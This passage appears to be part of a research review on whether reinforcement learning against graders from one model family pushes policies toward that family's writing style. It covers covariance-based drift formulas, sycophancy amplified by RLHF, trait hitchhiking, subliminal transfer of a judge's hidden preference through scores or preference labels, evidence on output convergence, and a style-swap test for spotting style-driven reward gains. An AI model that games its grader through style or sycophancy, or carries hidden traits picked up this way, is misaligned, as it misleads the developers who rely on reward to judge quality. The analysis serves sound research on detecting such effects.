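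The KL penalty does little to stop a policy from shifting toward a style it already uses. If the policy starts with a style in 10% of its responses and switches to it entirely, the KL divergence rises by only $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats, per response. Over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token, too little to notice in a per-token average.

Differences in quality don't cancel the effect either. If quality varies independently of style, $\exp(r/\beta)$ splits into a factor for quality and a factor for style, and the favored style ends with the same share as it would if quality didn't vary. Training reduces the style's share only if answers in that style tend to be worse by enough to outweigh the bonus.

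This analysis describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but real runs stop earlier. GRPO also changes the effective size of the style bonus, because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards in each group. If 10% of the responses in a group have the favored style and nothing else affects reward, the standard deviation is 0.06, so the reward gap of 0.2 between responses with and without the style becomes 3.3. If quality also contributes to reward with a standard deviation of 1, the gap stays close to 0.2. A style bonus therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are about equally good.

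### Variation among the policy's own attempts

Fein and colleagues found, across responses from 24 language models, that reward correlates with how typical a response is of certain models. Reinforcement learning instead compares several attempts by one policy at the same prompt, and a correlation across models can vanish among those attempts.

Suppose strong models use headings in every answer, weak models use none, and the grader scores only correctness. Headings then correlate with reward across all the models' answers. But if one policy uses headings in half of its attempts, and they don't affect correctness, its attempts with and without headings score the same on average, so training doesn't favor either. Conversely, a feature unrelated to reward across models may separate one policy's good attempts from its bad ones.

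Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact rule. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any feature of a response, such as whether it uses the favored style. At the optimum, the average of $g$ for a prompt changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\, r)$$

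where the approximation holds when $\beta$ is large, so that training moves the policy only a little. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) The subscript on the covariance is the important part: it covers the starting policy's own responses to that prompt. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward, where $p$ is the share of responses with the feature. In the example above it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. With $\beta$ at 1, the approximation predicts a rise of 1.8 percentage points, close to the exact 1.9.

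The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the policy uses a style half the time and shrinks toward zero as use approaches always or never. A similar rule applies to a graded feature such as typicality. If the typicality of a policy's attempts follows a normal distribution with variance $v$, and each unit of typicality adds $b$ to the reward, average typicality at the optimum shifts by $bv/\beta$. A policy whose attempts have a third of the standard deviation therefore shifts a ninth as far. Answers from 24 models probably vary in style much more than one policy's attempts do, so a correlation measured across those answers could greatly overstate the pressure on a policy.

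When training is strong, comparing average rewards can also wrongly predict whether a style will become more common. Suppose plain responses all score 0, while in another style 90% of responses score −0.2 and 10% score +0.5. The second style has a lower average (−0.13), and with $\beta$ at 1 its share falls. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its share rises because the few high scores dominate the exponential.

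A bonus that every attempt earns equally has no effect on the policy, because it adds nothing to the covariance. If a Llama-based grader scores Llama-like text higher and a Llama policy's attempts are all equally Llama-like, the bonus raises the reported reward without changing the policy. Training would push a policy from another family toward Llama's style if only some of its attempts resembled Llama's.

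This may help to explain why, in *RewardBench 2*, Tulu 3 improved more reliably under reward models that shared its starting point than under those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. The related reward models may have given all of Tulu's attempts about the same style bonus, while the Llama Instruct ones favored whichever attempts looked most like Llama Instruct's. The other explanation is that the Llama Instruct reward models were less accurate on Tulu's responses. If style was the cause, policies trained with those reward models should have become more typical of Llama Instruct, which wouldn't necessarily have happened if the cause was inaccuracy.

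### Testing whether reward tilt predicts drift

Shapira and colleagues tested their prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt they collected 128 responses, half from a model told to agree with the user and half from a model told to correct the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score, which the researchers call positive reward tilt.

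They then applied best-of-N selection to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on prompts with negative tilt. The tilt came from a different model's responses, so a measurement on one model's text can predict the direction of change for another, at least when the measurement compares responses to the same prompt.

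This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns selection rather than training. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the starting model. They compared the two only on the full set of prompts, so the result doesn't show that training raised sycophancy where the tilt was positive and lowered it where the tilt was negative. Agreeing with a false claim is also a matter of content rather than style. The same measurement would work for style, though, if it compared responses in the favored style with responses in a different style, instead of agreement with correction.

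### Traits that spread without earning reward

A policy can also move toward a style that its grader doesn't reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes under natural selection:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a response shows the trait, $T$ is the trait's average level in the policy's responses, and $\omega$ is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If 10% of responses are in the favored style, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.18 and the probability of all others by 0.98, the covariance is 0.018 and the style's share rises to 11.8%. The equation is exact for any trait that a reader could identify from the text alone. But it only describes a change that has already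 happened, and can't forecast a whole run, because the covariance changes as the policy does.

Soubki and colleagues simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. Every response had a hidden quality and could also have a trait. Reward depended only on quality, but the trait still spread when it was more common among the good responses and declined when it was more common among the bad ones. It could not spread if no response had it.

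They saw the same thing in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. They rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, with three runs for each rate. They measured sycophancy as how often a wrong hint changed the model's answer to match it. When hints were right at most 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, the model ended up ignoring them. In one of the three runs at 50%, and two of the three at both 75% and 90%, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. The Price equation accounted for the measured changes to within 0.016 on average.

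The same could happen with style. Suppose a policy's better answers tend to resemble Claude's, perhaps because it learned both skill and style from Claude's text. Training with an unbiased grader would then make the policy write more like Claude, so a developer who saw the resemblance grow during training could not conclude that the grader rewarded the style itself. The hint experiment also shows how much runs with identical settings can differ.

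Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI laboratories study the same problem more broadly in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They focus mainly on misaligned traits, but the same question arises for habits of style.

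### A preference that passes through scores alone

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Keuntae Kim and Yong Suk Choi trained student models only on a judge's scores and found that the students could still pick up the judge's hidden preference. The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each judge was the same model as its student, but prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, under rules that kept out the animals' names, and never saw any text by the judge. Training used GRPO with eight attempts per prompt, a KL penalty and 80 steps.

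Reinforcement learning changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and saw the same prompts, but one student's judge preferred, say, otters and the other's preferred beavers. After training, the researchers measured how much more probability each student assigned to "otter" than to "beaver" in sentences about its favorite animal. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in this measure, in log probability.

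The experiment had 48 cells, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi dropped two cells because the student broke the list rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved toward its judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount. The false-discovery rate was 5%, so about one in twenty such findings would be false. Six of those 17 cells used only numbers. No cell showed a reliable movement in the opposite direction.

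The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035, typical of the successful cells, means that the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired students. Across the successful cells, this difference ranged from about 2% to 18%. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve cells, the students' choices shifted in two, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

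A second experiment confirmed that the difference between the judges was responsible for the transfer. Kim and Choi scored every response with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the part on which they differed. When they trained on the average alone, the transfer disappeared in both cells they tried, although the policy moved just as far from its starting point overall. The part on which the judges differed made up only a few percent of the variation in reward. The preference also survived when the researchers replaced the scores with ranks, so a judge that only ranks responses could pass it on.

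Kim and Choi explain the successes and failures with four stages. In the first stage, emission, the judge's preference must show up in its scores. It did in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name and numbers of a certain size. In the second stage, absorption, the strings that the judge favors must also move the student toward the animal. Raising the probability of one list slightly changes the student's weights, which may make "otter" more or less probable. Absorption is the correlation between these side effects and the difference in the judges' scores. In the third stage, transfer, the small effects must add up over the whole run instead of canceling as the policy changes. In the last stage, behavior, the shift must reach the form of the word that the student would use in an answer. One cell had twice the transfer of another but no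 change in its choices, because the shift did not reach the capitalized singular form that begins direct answers.

Much of the effect comes from having the animal's name in the judge's prompt at all, so it is a stretch to call what transfers a preference. Judges told "You hate X" mostly had the same leaning toward larger or smaller numbers as judges told "You love X". Kim and Choi retrained six cells with different instructions. The love version transferred in five, the hate version in three, and a neutral mention of the animal in two.

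The experiment also differed from ordinary judging in using log probability as the reward instead of a grade for quality. The student's list earned more reward the more probable the judge found it, so the highest reward went to whatever the judge itself would most probably have written. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favor text they find more probable, so grades may also reward resemblance to the judge, but log probability does so far more directly. The trait in the experiment was also a liking for otters rather than a style. The experiment shows that a trait can pass through scores alone, which makes premise 3 more plausible but does not test it.

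### When the judge is another model

Kim and Choi found that transfer depended on whether the judge and student were the same model, and that being from the same family was not enough. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen judging the Llama student and Llama judging the Qwen student, none of the 46 cells showed reliable transfer. They also tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families in eight cells where transfer had worked before. Those cells showed no reliable transfer either, even when the judge came from the student's own family.

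Absorption was the step that failed. The other judges' scores showed preferences, but their score differences correlated at no more than 0.12 with those of the student's own judge, so they didn't favor the strings that would have moved that student. Kim and Choi claim only that they did not detect transfer. With eight pairs of students in each cell, they could easily have missed a weak effect.

Style might cross between families more easily than this. Across the Qwen student's invented-word cells, the Llama judge's absorption correlated with the amount of transfer at 0.84, though no single cell reached significance. Kim and Choi attribute this to the one cue that both families' judges share, the letters of the animals' names. Nothing similar happened with numbers, where the families share no cue. Bold text, headings and direct openings are shared cues, since a grader from any family can respond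 to them, and raising the probability of responses with headings makes headings more probable in any policy.

Preference data can also carry hidden traits to unrelated models when someone selects it for that purpose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which gives a small OLMo model a hidden instruction and chooses preference pairs based on how the instruction shifts the model's outputs. DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait in the OLMo model and in four others, including a Llama and a Qwen model. A comparison with random subsets of the same data rules out a general effect of DPO. Deliberate selection is much stronger than a grader's incidental leanings, so the result shows that traits can transfer between model families more than it shows that they usually do.

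Kim and Choi built on *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), which studied DPO with a biased judge. In that study, Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge, a second copy of the model, computed each sequence's probability with and without an instruction to love a certain animal. The sequence whose probability rose most with the instruction became the preferred response, and the one whose probability rose least became the rejected response. Each pair's label carries only one bit, yet training on the labels shifted the student model's preferences toward the animal, and training on reversed labels shifted them away. For cats, the gap between students trained on the original and reversed labels was about eleven times as large with DPO as with ordinary training on the preferred sequences alone. The effect was weakest for pandas.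 In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect.

The labels in that study are cleaner than any real grader's because subtracting the neutral judge's score leaves only the effect of the animal instruction. Kim and Choi calculate that the same subtraction would remove between 96 and 99.6% of the judges' effect in their own design. Most judges choose by writing an answer, and Magistrali and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt with judges of that kind. Li and colleagues used such judges with ordinary text and found only a small leakage score under DPO.

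### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi also ran twelve cells, each with 40 pairs of students, using traits closer to style. They instructed one judge to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers.

Seven cells showed reliable transfer at some point in training, and six showed it at the end, four toward the judge's trait and two away from it. The harsh judge had the largest effect, on the Qwen student with invented words, where the average shift was almost as large as its standard deviation across pairs. All five cells without reliable transfer had the Llama student, and three of them showed no transfer at any step. Absorption, measured before training, was closest to zero in those three cells. It also predicted the direction in which the other nine first moved, but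 the two that ended up moving away from the judge's trait had first moved toward it.

These measurements concern the student's descriptions of itself. Kim and Choi asked the student questions such as how it replies and compared the probabilities of answers like "I am harsh" and "I am gentle". The choices implied by those probabilities moved toward the judge's trait in three cells, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi did not check whether the student's answers to ordinary questions became harsher, and a model's description of its style can differ from how it writes.

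### One policy under several graders

None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train one policy under graders from different families and measure whether its style moved toward the style each grader favors. Kim and Choi changed the judge's family but measured animal preferences. *RewardBench 2* trained one policy with 17 reward models and measured benchmark scores. Zhu and colleagues corrected a grader's bias and measured how well the policy followed instructions.

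Such an experiment could start from a policy whose family supplies none of the graders, say an OLMo model, with reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from different bases on identical preference pairs, and doing the same here would leave the base model as the only difference between graders. Every run would share the same prompts, KL penalty and number of steps. Let $T_{gf}$ be the change during training in how typical the policy's responses are of family $f$ when the grader comes from family $g$. Fein and colleagues' measure of typicality would supply the numbers, using prompts held out from training. The quantity of interest is then

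$$T_{ff} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g \neq f} T_{gf}$$

with three families, so that two other graders enter the average. It compares graders while holding the family fixed, as Awuni and colleagues did with judges. If Qwen's style is simply better, or if reinforcement learning pushes every policy toward it, the movement toward Qwen appears under all three graders and cancels.

This comparison would miss a favorite that all the graders share. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had their highest correlation with text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, whatever their own base. To catch that case, the researchers would sample many attempts per prompt from the starting policy, calculate the within-prompt covariance between each grader's reward and each family's typicality, and check whether those covariances predict $T_{gf}$. They would also need runs where a program checks the answers instead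 of a grader, because Soubki and colleagues' results show that a style can spread just by accompanying correct answers. In another set of runs, they could first distill the policy lightly on one family's text. If the KL formula is a good guide, raising that style's starting share from 1% to 10% should let a modest bonus spread it much further.

Each condition would need many runs, because with only two or three per grader, chance differences between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the grader's family. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same Qwen3.5-2B model with GRPO 60 separate times, using the model's own rating of each answer as the reward, and every run produced different behavior. One trained model identified itself as Llama-3, and another answered in strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project, and its variation is probably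 extreme because the ratings had no criteria and the grader changed along with the policy.

A preliminary test might need no new training. Frick and colleagues' nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differ only in which reward model chose their DPO pairs. If those copies still exist, researchers could measure how typical each one's responses are of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and check whether the copies differ as their reward models' preferences would predict.

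## Whether model outputs are converging, and whether shared graders cause it

Under Premise 5, models across the field should become more alike if many developers train against related graders. Researchers have found a lot of sameness in model outputs, but not all of it is relevant. One kind is repetition, where a model asked fifty times for a metaphor about time may write almost the same sentence each time. Another is a shared idea, where twenty models may all compare time to a river. A third is a shared style, where the models may compare time to different things but all open with "Certainly!", put the metaphor in bold and close with an offer to write another.

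If models imitated the writing of a favored model family, their styles would become similar. Models can repeat themselves or share ideas without writing alike, so evidence of repetition or shared ideas gives the premise little support.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that model outputs are similar. The study took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from each of more than 70 models. It measured the similarity of each pair of responses by comparing their embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs of responses to different requests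 scored 0.1 to 0.2.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, although this is less surprising for models from one family. The paper also plotted 1,250 metaphors about time from 25 models and described two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

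Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked these results, partly with the original data. They rejected the claim that the responses form two clusters. In their own data, a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. They also had a language model label what each response compared time to, allowing more than one comparison per response. Among 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Among 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Both sets had one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested.

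A larger problem is that two answers to the same request share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often their length, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the low end of Jiang and colleagues' averages between models. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm had sorted the ideas.

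Some of the effect remains. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But that test compared responses from the same model, so the higher rate is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models converge. The river metaphor is stronger evidence that models share an idea, because it dominated responses from 15 models by three developers.

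To look for similarity between models, Jiang and colleagues also pooled 25 models' responses to each request and took the 50 most similar. On average, about 8 models contributed to each set of 50. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be 1 if each model's responses formed a separate group, and about 22 if responses didn't depend on which model wrote them. Nobody knows how many of 25 truly diverse writers would contribute to each set.

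The two papers also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to add variety, found that most of the similarity remained, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied embeddings just by rewording the prompt, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were still good.

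### A comparison with people

People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so models that do it may only be writing as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human responses to compare with the models' responses, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with humans on a simpler task. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. He counted exact matches, so the results do not depend on embeddings. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word.

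For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with published data on people's first answers. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of model responses and 36% of human ones, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the difference in procedure. Models do share ideas more than people do, at least in one-word answers, though such answers have almost no style.

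### Similar ideas in different words

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured content and style separately. The researchers collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended prompts and compared them on 25 measures. The models looked nearly interchangeable when compared by embeddings. The average embedding distance was 0.10 between two responses from one model, 0.18 between responses from different models and 0.90 between random pairs. Formatting and ways of addressing the reader distinguished the models much more clearly. The table shows how often two responses to the same prompt differed on each feature.

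| Whether the response has | Both from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | 8% | 40% |
| A stock opening | 7% | 32% |
| A stock closing | 10% | 30% |
| Bold or italics | 7% | 24% |
| A list | 7% | 16% |

Embeddings mostly miss these habits. When people rated how similar 90 pairs of responses were in form, their ratings correlated at 0.59 with whether the responses matched in using lists, but at only 0.14 with embedding similarity, which was not statistically significant. In the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, responses to different prompts had an average embedding similarity of 0.111 if one model wrote both and 0.109 if two models did. The first number should have been clearly higher if embeddings captured a model's style well. Embedding studies of convergence therefore mostly measure content, and they can neither confirm nor rule out a shared style.

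Classifiers can pick up style more easily. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on 10,000 responses each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, so much of the signal is in word choice. Accuracy was 73.1% when they kept only the formatting marks.

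Some of the signal is in content too. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model paraphrased the responses and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, but it fell to 58.1% for one-paragraph summaries. A paraphrase may keep traces of the original's structure and level of detail, so these figures do not cleanly separate content from style.

Models that look alike by one measure can still be easy to tell apart, because a classifier needs only a small, consistent difference. Suppose one model's sentences average 18 words and another's average 20, and each model's responses vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. A guess based on sentence length alone would identify the model correctly about 84% of the time. If the gap shrinks to 1.5 words and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the averages are closer, but the guess is right about 93% of the time. A classifier also combines many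 such features. High accuracy therefore shows that the models are not identical, but not that they are far apart or moving apart.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, as expected if families share a style. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models' explanations of statistics problems and found that wording was only slightly more similar within a developer's models (0.509 on average) than between developers (0.481).

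### Changes over time

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) studied 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared only models from different providers released at about the same time. On a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues used, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell in all 1,000 resamplings of the models. Patel and colleagues cannot rule out distillation or shared training data as the cause.

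Style shows no such general trend. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open families, using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, in line with the other study. But models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. They became more alike in whether they used lists (distance down 40%) and in how they divided text into paragraphs (down 22%). They became less alike in stock openings (distance up 85%), stock closings (up 169%) and variety of vocabulary (up 78%). Each model also became more consistent with itself on most measures, which would make it easier to identify.

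Parikh's data on one-word answers also show a mixed trend. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved toward the common answers over successive releases, while several recent Claude models moved away from them. After separating small models from large ones, he found no significant trend across the six major providers.

### Five possible causes

Related graders are only one possible reason for models to become alike, and the explanations make different predictions.

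| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Developers train on the same web documents | Base models share ideas before any post-training |
| Those documents contain more and more AI text | Newer base models are more alike than older ones and write more like assistants |
| Developers distill from the same teachers | Students become alike when they train on example answers, and resemble the teacher |
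| Developers use the same preference data | Models become alike during preference training, and adopt whatever the data favor |
| Developers use related graders | Models that share a grader become more alike than models that do not, even with the same prompts and other data |

The last two causes are hard to separate in practice because reward models learn from preference data. Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs may favor similar outputs even if they have different base models.

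Shared documents explain part of the agreement on ideas. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave three base models, which had no post-training, the start of an assistant's reply, "Sure! Happy to help", and had them complete metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its attempts, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. A base model can therefore repeat itself heavily, and different base models often, but not always, settle on the same idea.

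The evidence for AI text in the web data is weak. Qwen3 settled on its favorites with less prompting than the other two models, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this may reflect assistant-like text in its pretraining data. But this is only one model, and its developer might have included such text on purpose.

The clearest evidence for a cause of convergence in style is for distillation. Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT conversations. A classifier had told the two families apart 96.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 59.8% on the newly trained models, where chance is 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the teacher's text determined the style almost regardless of the base model, without any grader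 being used.

Sun and colleagues also left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and checked which of the others it named as the source of that model's responses. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and often attributed Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too. Those models may have learned from ChatGPT's text. But the classifier had to name one of the models it knew, so ChatGPT may just have had the most average style of the group.

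### Before and after preference training

Developers of open models sometimes publish a copy of a model after each stage of post-training. The stages are usually supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. If related graders caused most of the convergence in these models, the convergence should appear mainly at the DPO stage.

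Parikh tested three such series from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how often each copy gave the most common answer among his 105 models.

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Fine-tuning produced the largest rise in every series. Some of that rise comes from models learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also checked the probabilities that the base models gave to a short list of common answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern for repetition within a model. Responses to the same request were already very similar after fine-tuning, and the later stages made them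 only slightly more similar.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out ideas the base model already favored and cannot introduce new ones. They added one metaphor per topic to a small fine-tuning set. If the metaphor was already the model's favorite, it appeared in 48 to 92% of later responses. The model did not adopt strange metaphors, such as comparing time to a sandwich. But when they repeated a strange metaphor for time five to seven times, the model did learn it. This may explain why distillation transfers style much more easily than single ideas, since a teacher's habits recur in thousands of examples while a particular metaphor may appear once.

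Preference training reduces output variety more in some models than in others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length lost most of their variety during fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. Ordinary instruction-following models kept more variety through fine-tuning and then lost it under DPO. The paper advises developers who value diversity to avoid taking all their training text from one or two teachers. Its results concern variety within a model, so they do not show whether DPO made different models more alike.

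Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between models at each training stage, using the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 series. The embedding distance fell by about a third, from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.164. Overlap in wording also increased. This is the best evidence that preference training makes models converge, but it does not show that graders are the cause. One developer made both series, and they may share preference data, prompts and other choices as well as graders. Parikh's results suggest that such developer-specific causes matter, because DPO moved Tülu slightly away from the field's common answers.

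Style again showed a different pattern. Many of the differences between the two series in format and address appeared during fine-tuning. By the end of training, the series differed even more in headers and in stock openings and closings, but less in how heavily they used lists. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that post-training makes styles more distinct overall. Their classifier identified four instruction-tuned models 96.3% of the time and the corresponding base models 87.3% of the time. From formatting alone, it reached 77.7% for the tuned models and 38.5% for the base models. However, part of the difference comes from the task, because the base models were continuing web documents instead of answering questions.

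### What related graders could contribute

Related graders could still push models toward the same answer where many answers are equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from reward models and judges. The scores correlated less with the human averages on responses that people had rated about equally, and on those where people disagreed. This is partly a statistical effect, because any grader's correlation with human ratings falls when the ratings differ little. But training still shifts a policy toward whichever of two equally good answers the grader scores higher.

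For many models to end up with the same answer, their graders would also have to favor similar responses. The study compared graders with people but did not report whether the graders agreed with each other on these responses. Other evidence makes some shared preferences plausible. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested all favored Qwen2.5-7B most, and many reward models are built on Llama 3. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's and Qwen's models tended to resemble models outside their own families more than other models did. They suggest shared data or AI-written training text as possible reasons but leave the cause open.

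A direct test would take policies from several families, train some pairs against the same grader and others against unrelated graders, and keep everything else the same. If shared graders cause convergence, the pairs with a common grader should end up closer in style. None of these studies varied the grader in this way.

In the meantime, one can check whether models are converging on the features that graders are known to reward. If graders cause convergence, bold text should show it clearly, because the graders that Zhang and colleagues tested almost always preferred it. Yet two responses from different models are about three times as likely to differ in whether they use bold or italics as two responses from the same model. Developers may be limiting bold text deliberately, which would hide an effect of graders. The word "serendipity" is a smaller counterexample. The base version of OLMo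 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version chose it 14% of the time. DPO then reduced the share to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%, so graders' preferences probably don't explain the word's popularity, at least in this model.

Lists fit the premise better, since graders tend to reward them and models have become more alike in using them. But the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose structured answers about as often as reward models did. Models may have converged on lists mainly because readers like them, in which case little of the reward for lists is undeserved.

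## How to detect a reward gain that comes from style

Readers like lists and graders reward them, so a developer can't call a rise in reward a hack just because the new answers contain more lists. The developer needs to know how much of the rise comes from style and whether that style helps readers. Rewriting the answers can separate style from content. Other tests show only that reward has risen without an improvement in quality, or that the policy has begun to write like another model. The developer needs several of these tests to establish that a policy gained reward by imitating a favored model family.

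### Swapping the styles

Suppose a developer has a policy's answers to the same prompts from before and after training. A separate model rewrites each old answer in the new policy's style and each new answer in the old policy's style, keeping the content the same. The grader then scores all four versions. The table gives made-up average scores.

| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Old content | 1.0 | 1.6 |
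| New content | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Training raised the average reward from 1.0 to 1.8, a gain of 0.8. The new style adds 0.6 to the old content and 0.7 to the new content, or 0.65 on average. The new content adds 0.1 in the old style and 0.2 in the new style, or 0.15 on average. Style therefore accounts for 0.65 of the gain, about 81%, and content for 0.15. If $r_{cs}$ is the average score of content $c$ in style $s$, with 0 for old and 1 for new, the two parts are

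$$\text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{01}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{10})\big], \qquad \text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{10}-r_{00})+(r_{11}-r_{01})\big]$$

and they always add up to the whole gain. For a reward model, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a style bonus of 0.65 into a 66% chance of preferring the new style when the content is the same.

A result like this would support premise 2, that the grader rewards style, and would show that training had moved the policy toward a style that earns more. To find out whose style it was, the developer could also rewrite the old answers in the favored family's style and in the style of an equally capable unrelated family. If both rewrites raise the score by about 0.6, the grader is rewarding polish in general. The scores can't show whether the style deserves its reward, so people would have to compare the same content in both styles.

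### How the rewriter can bias the result

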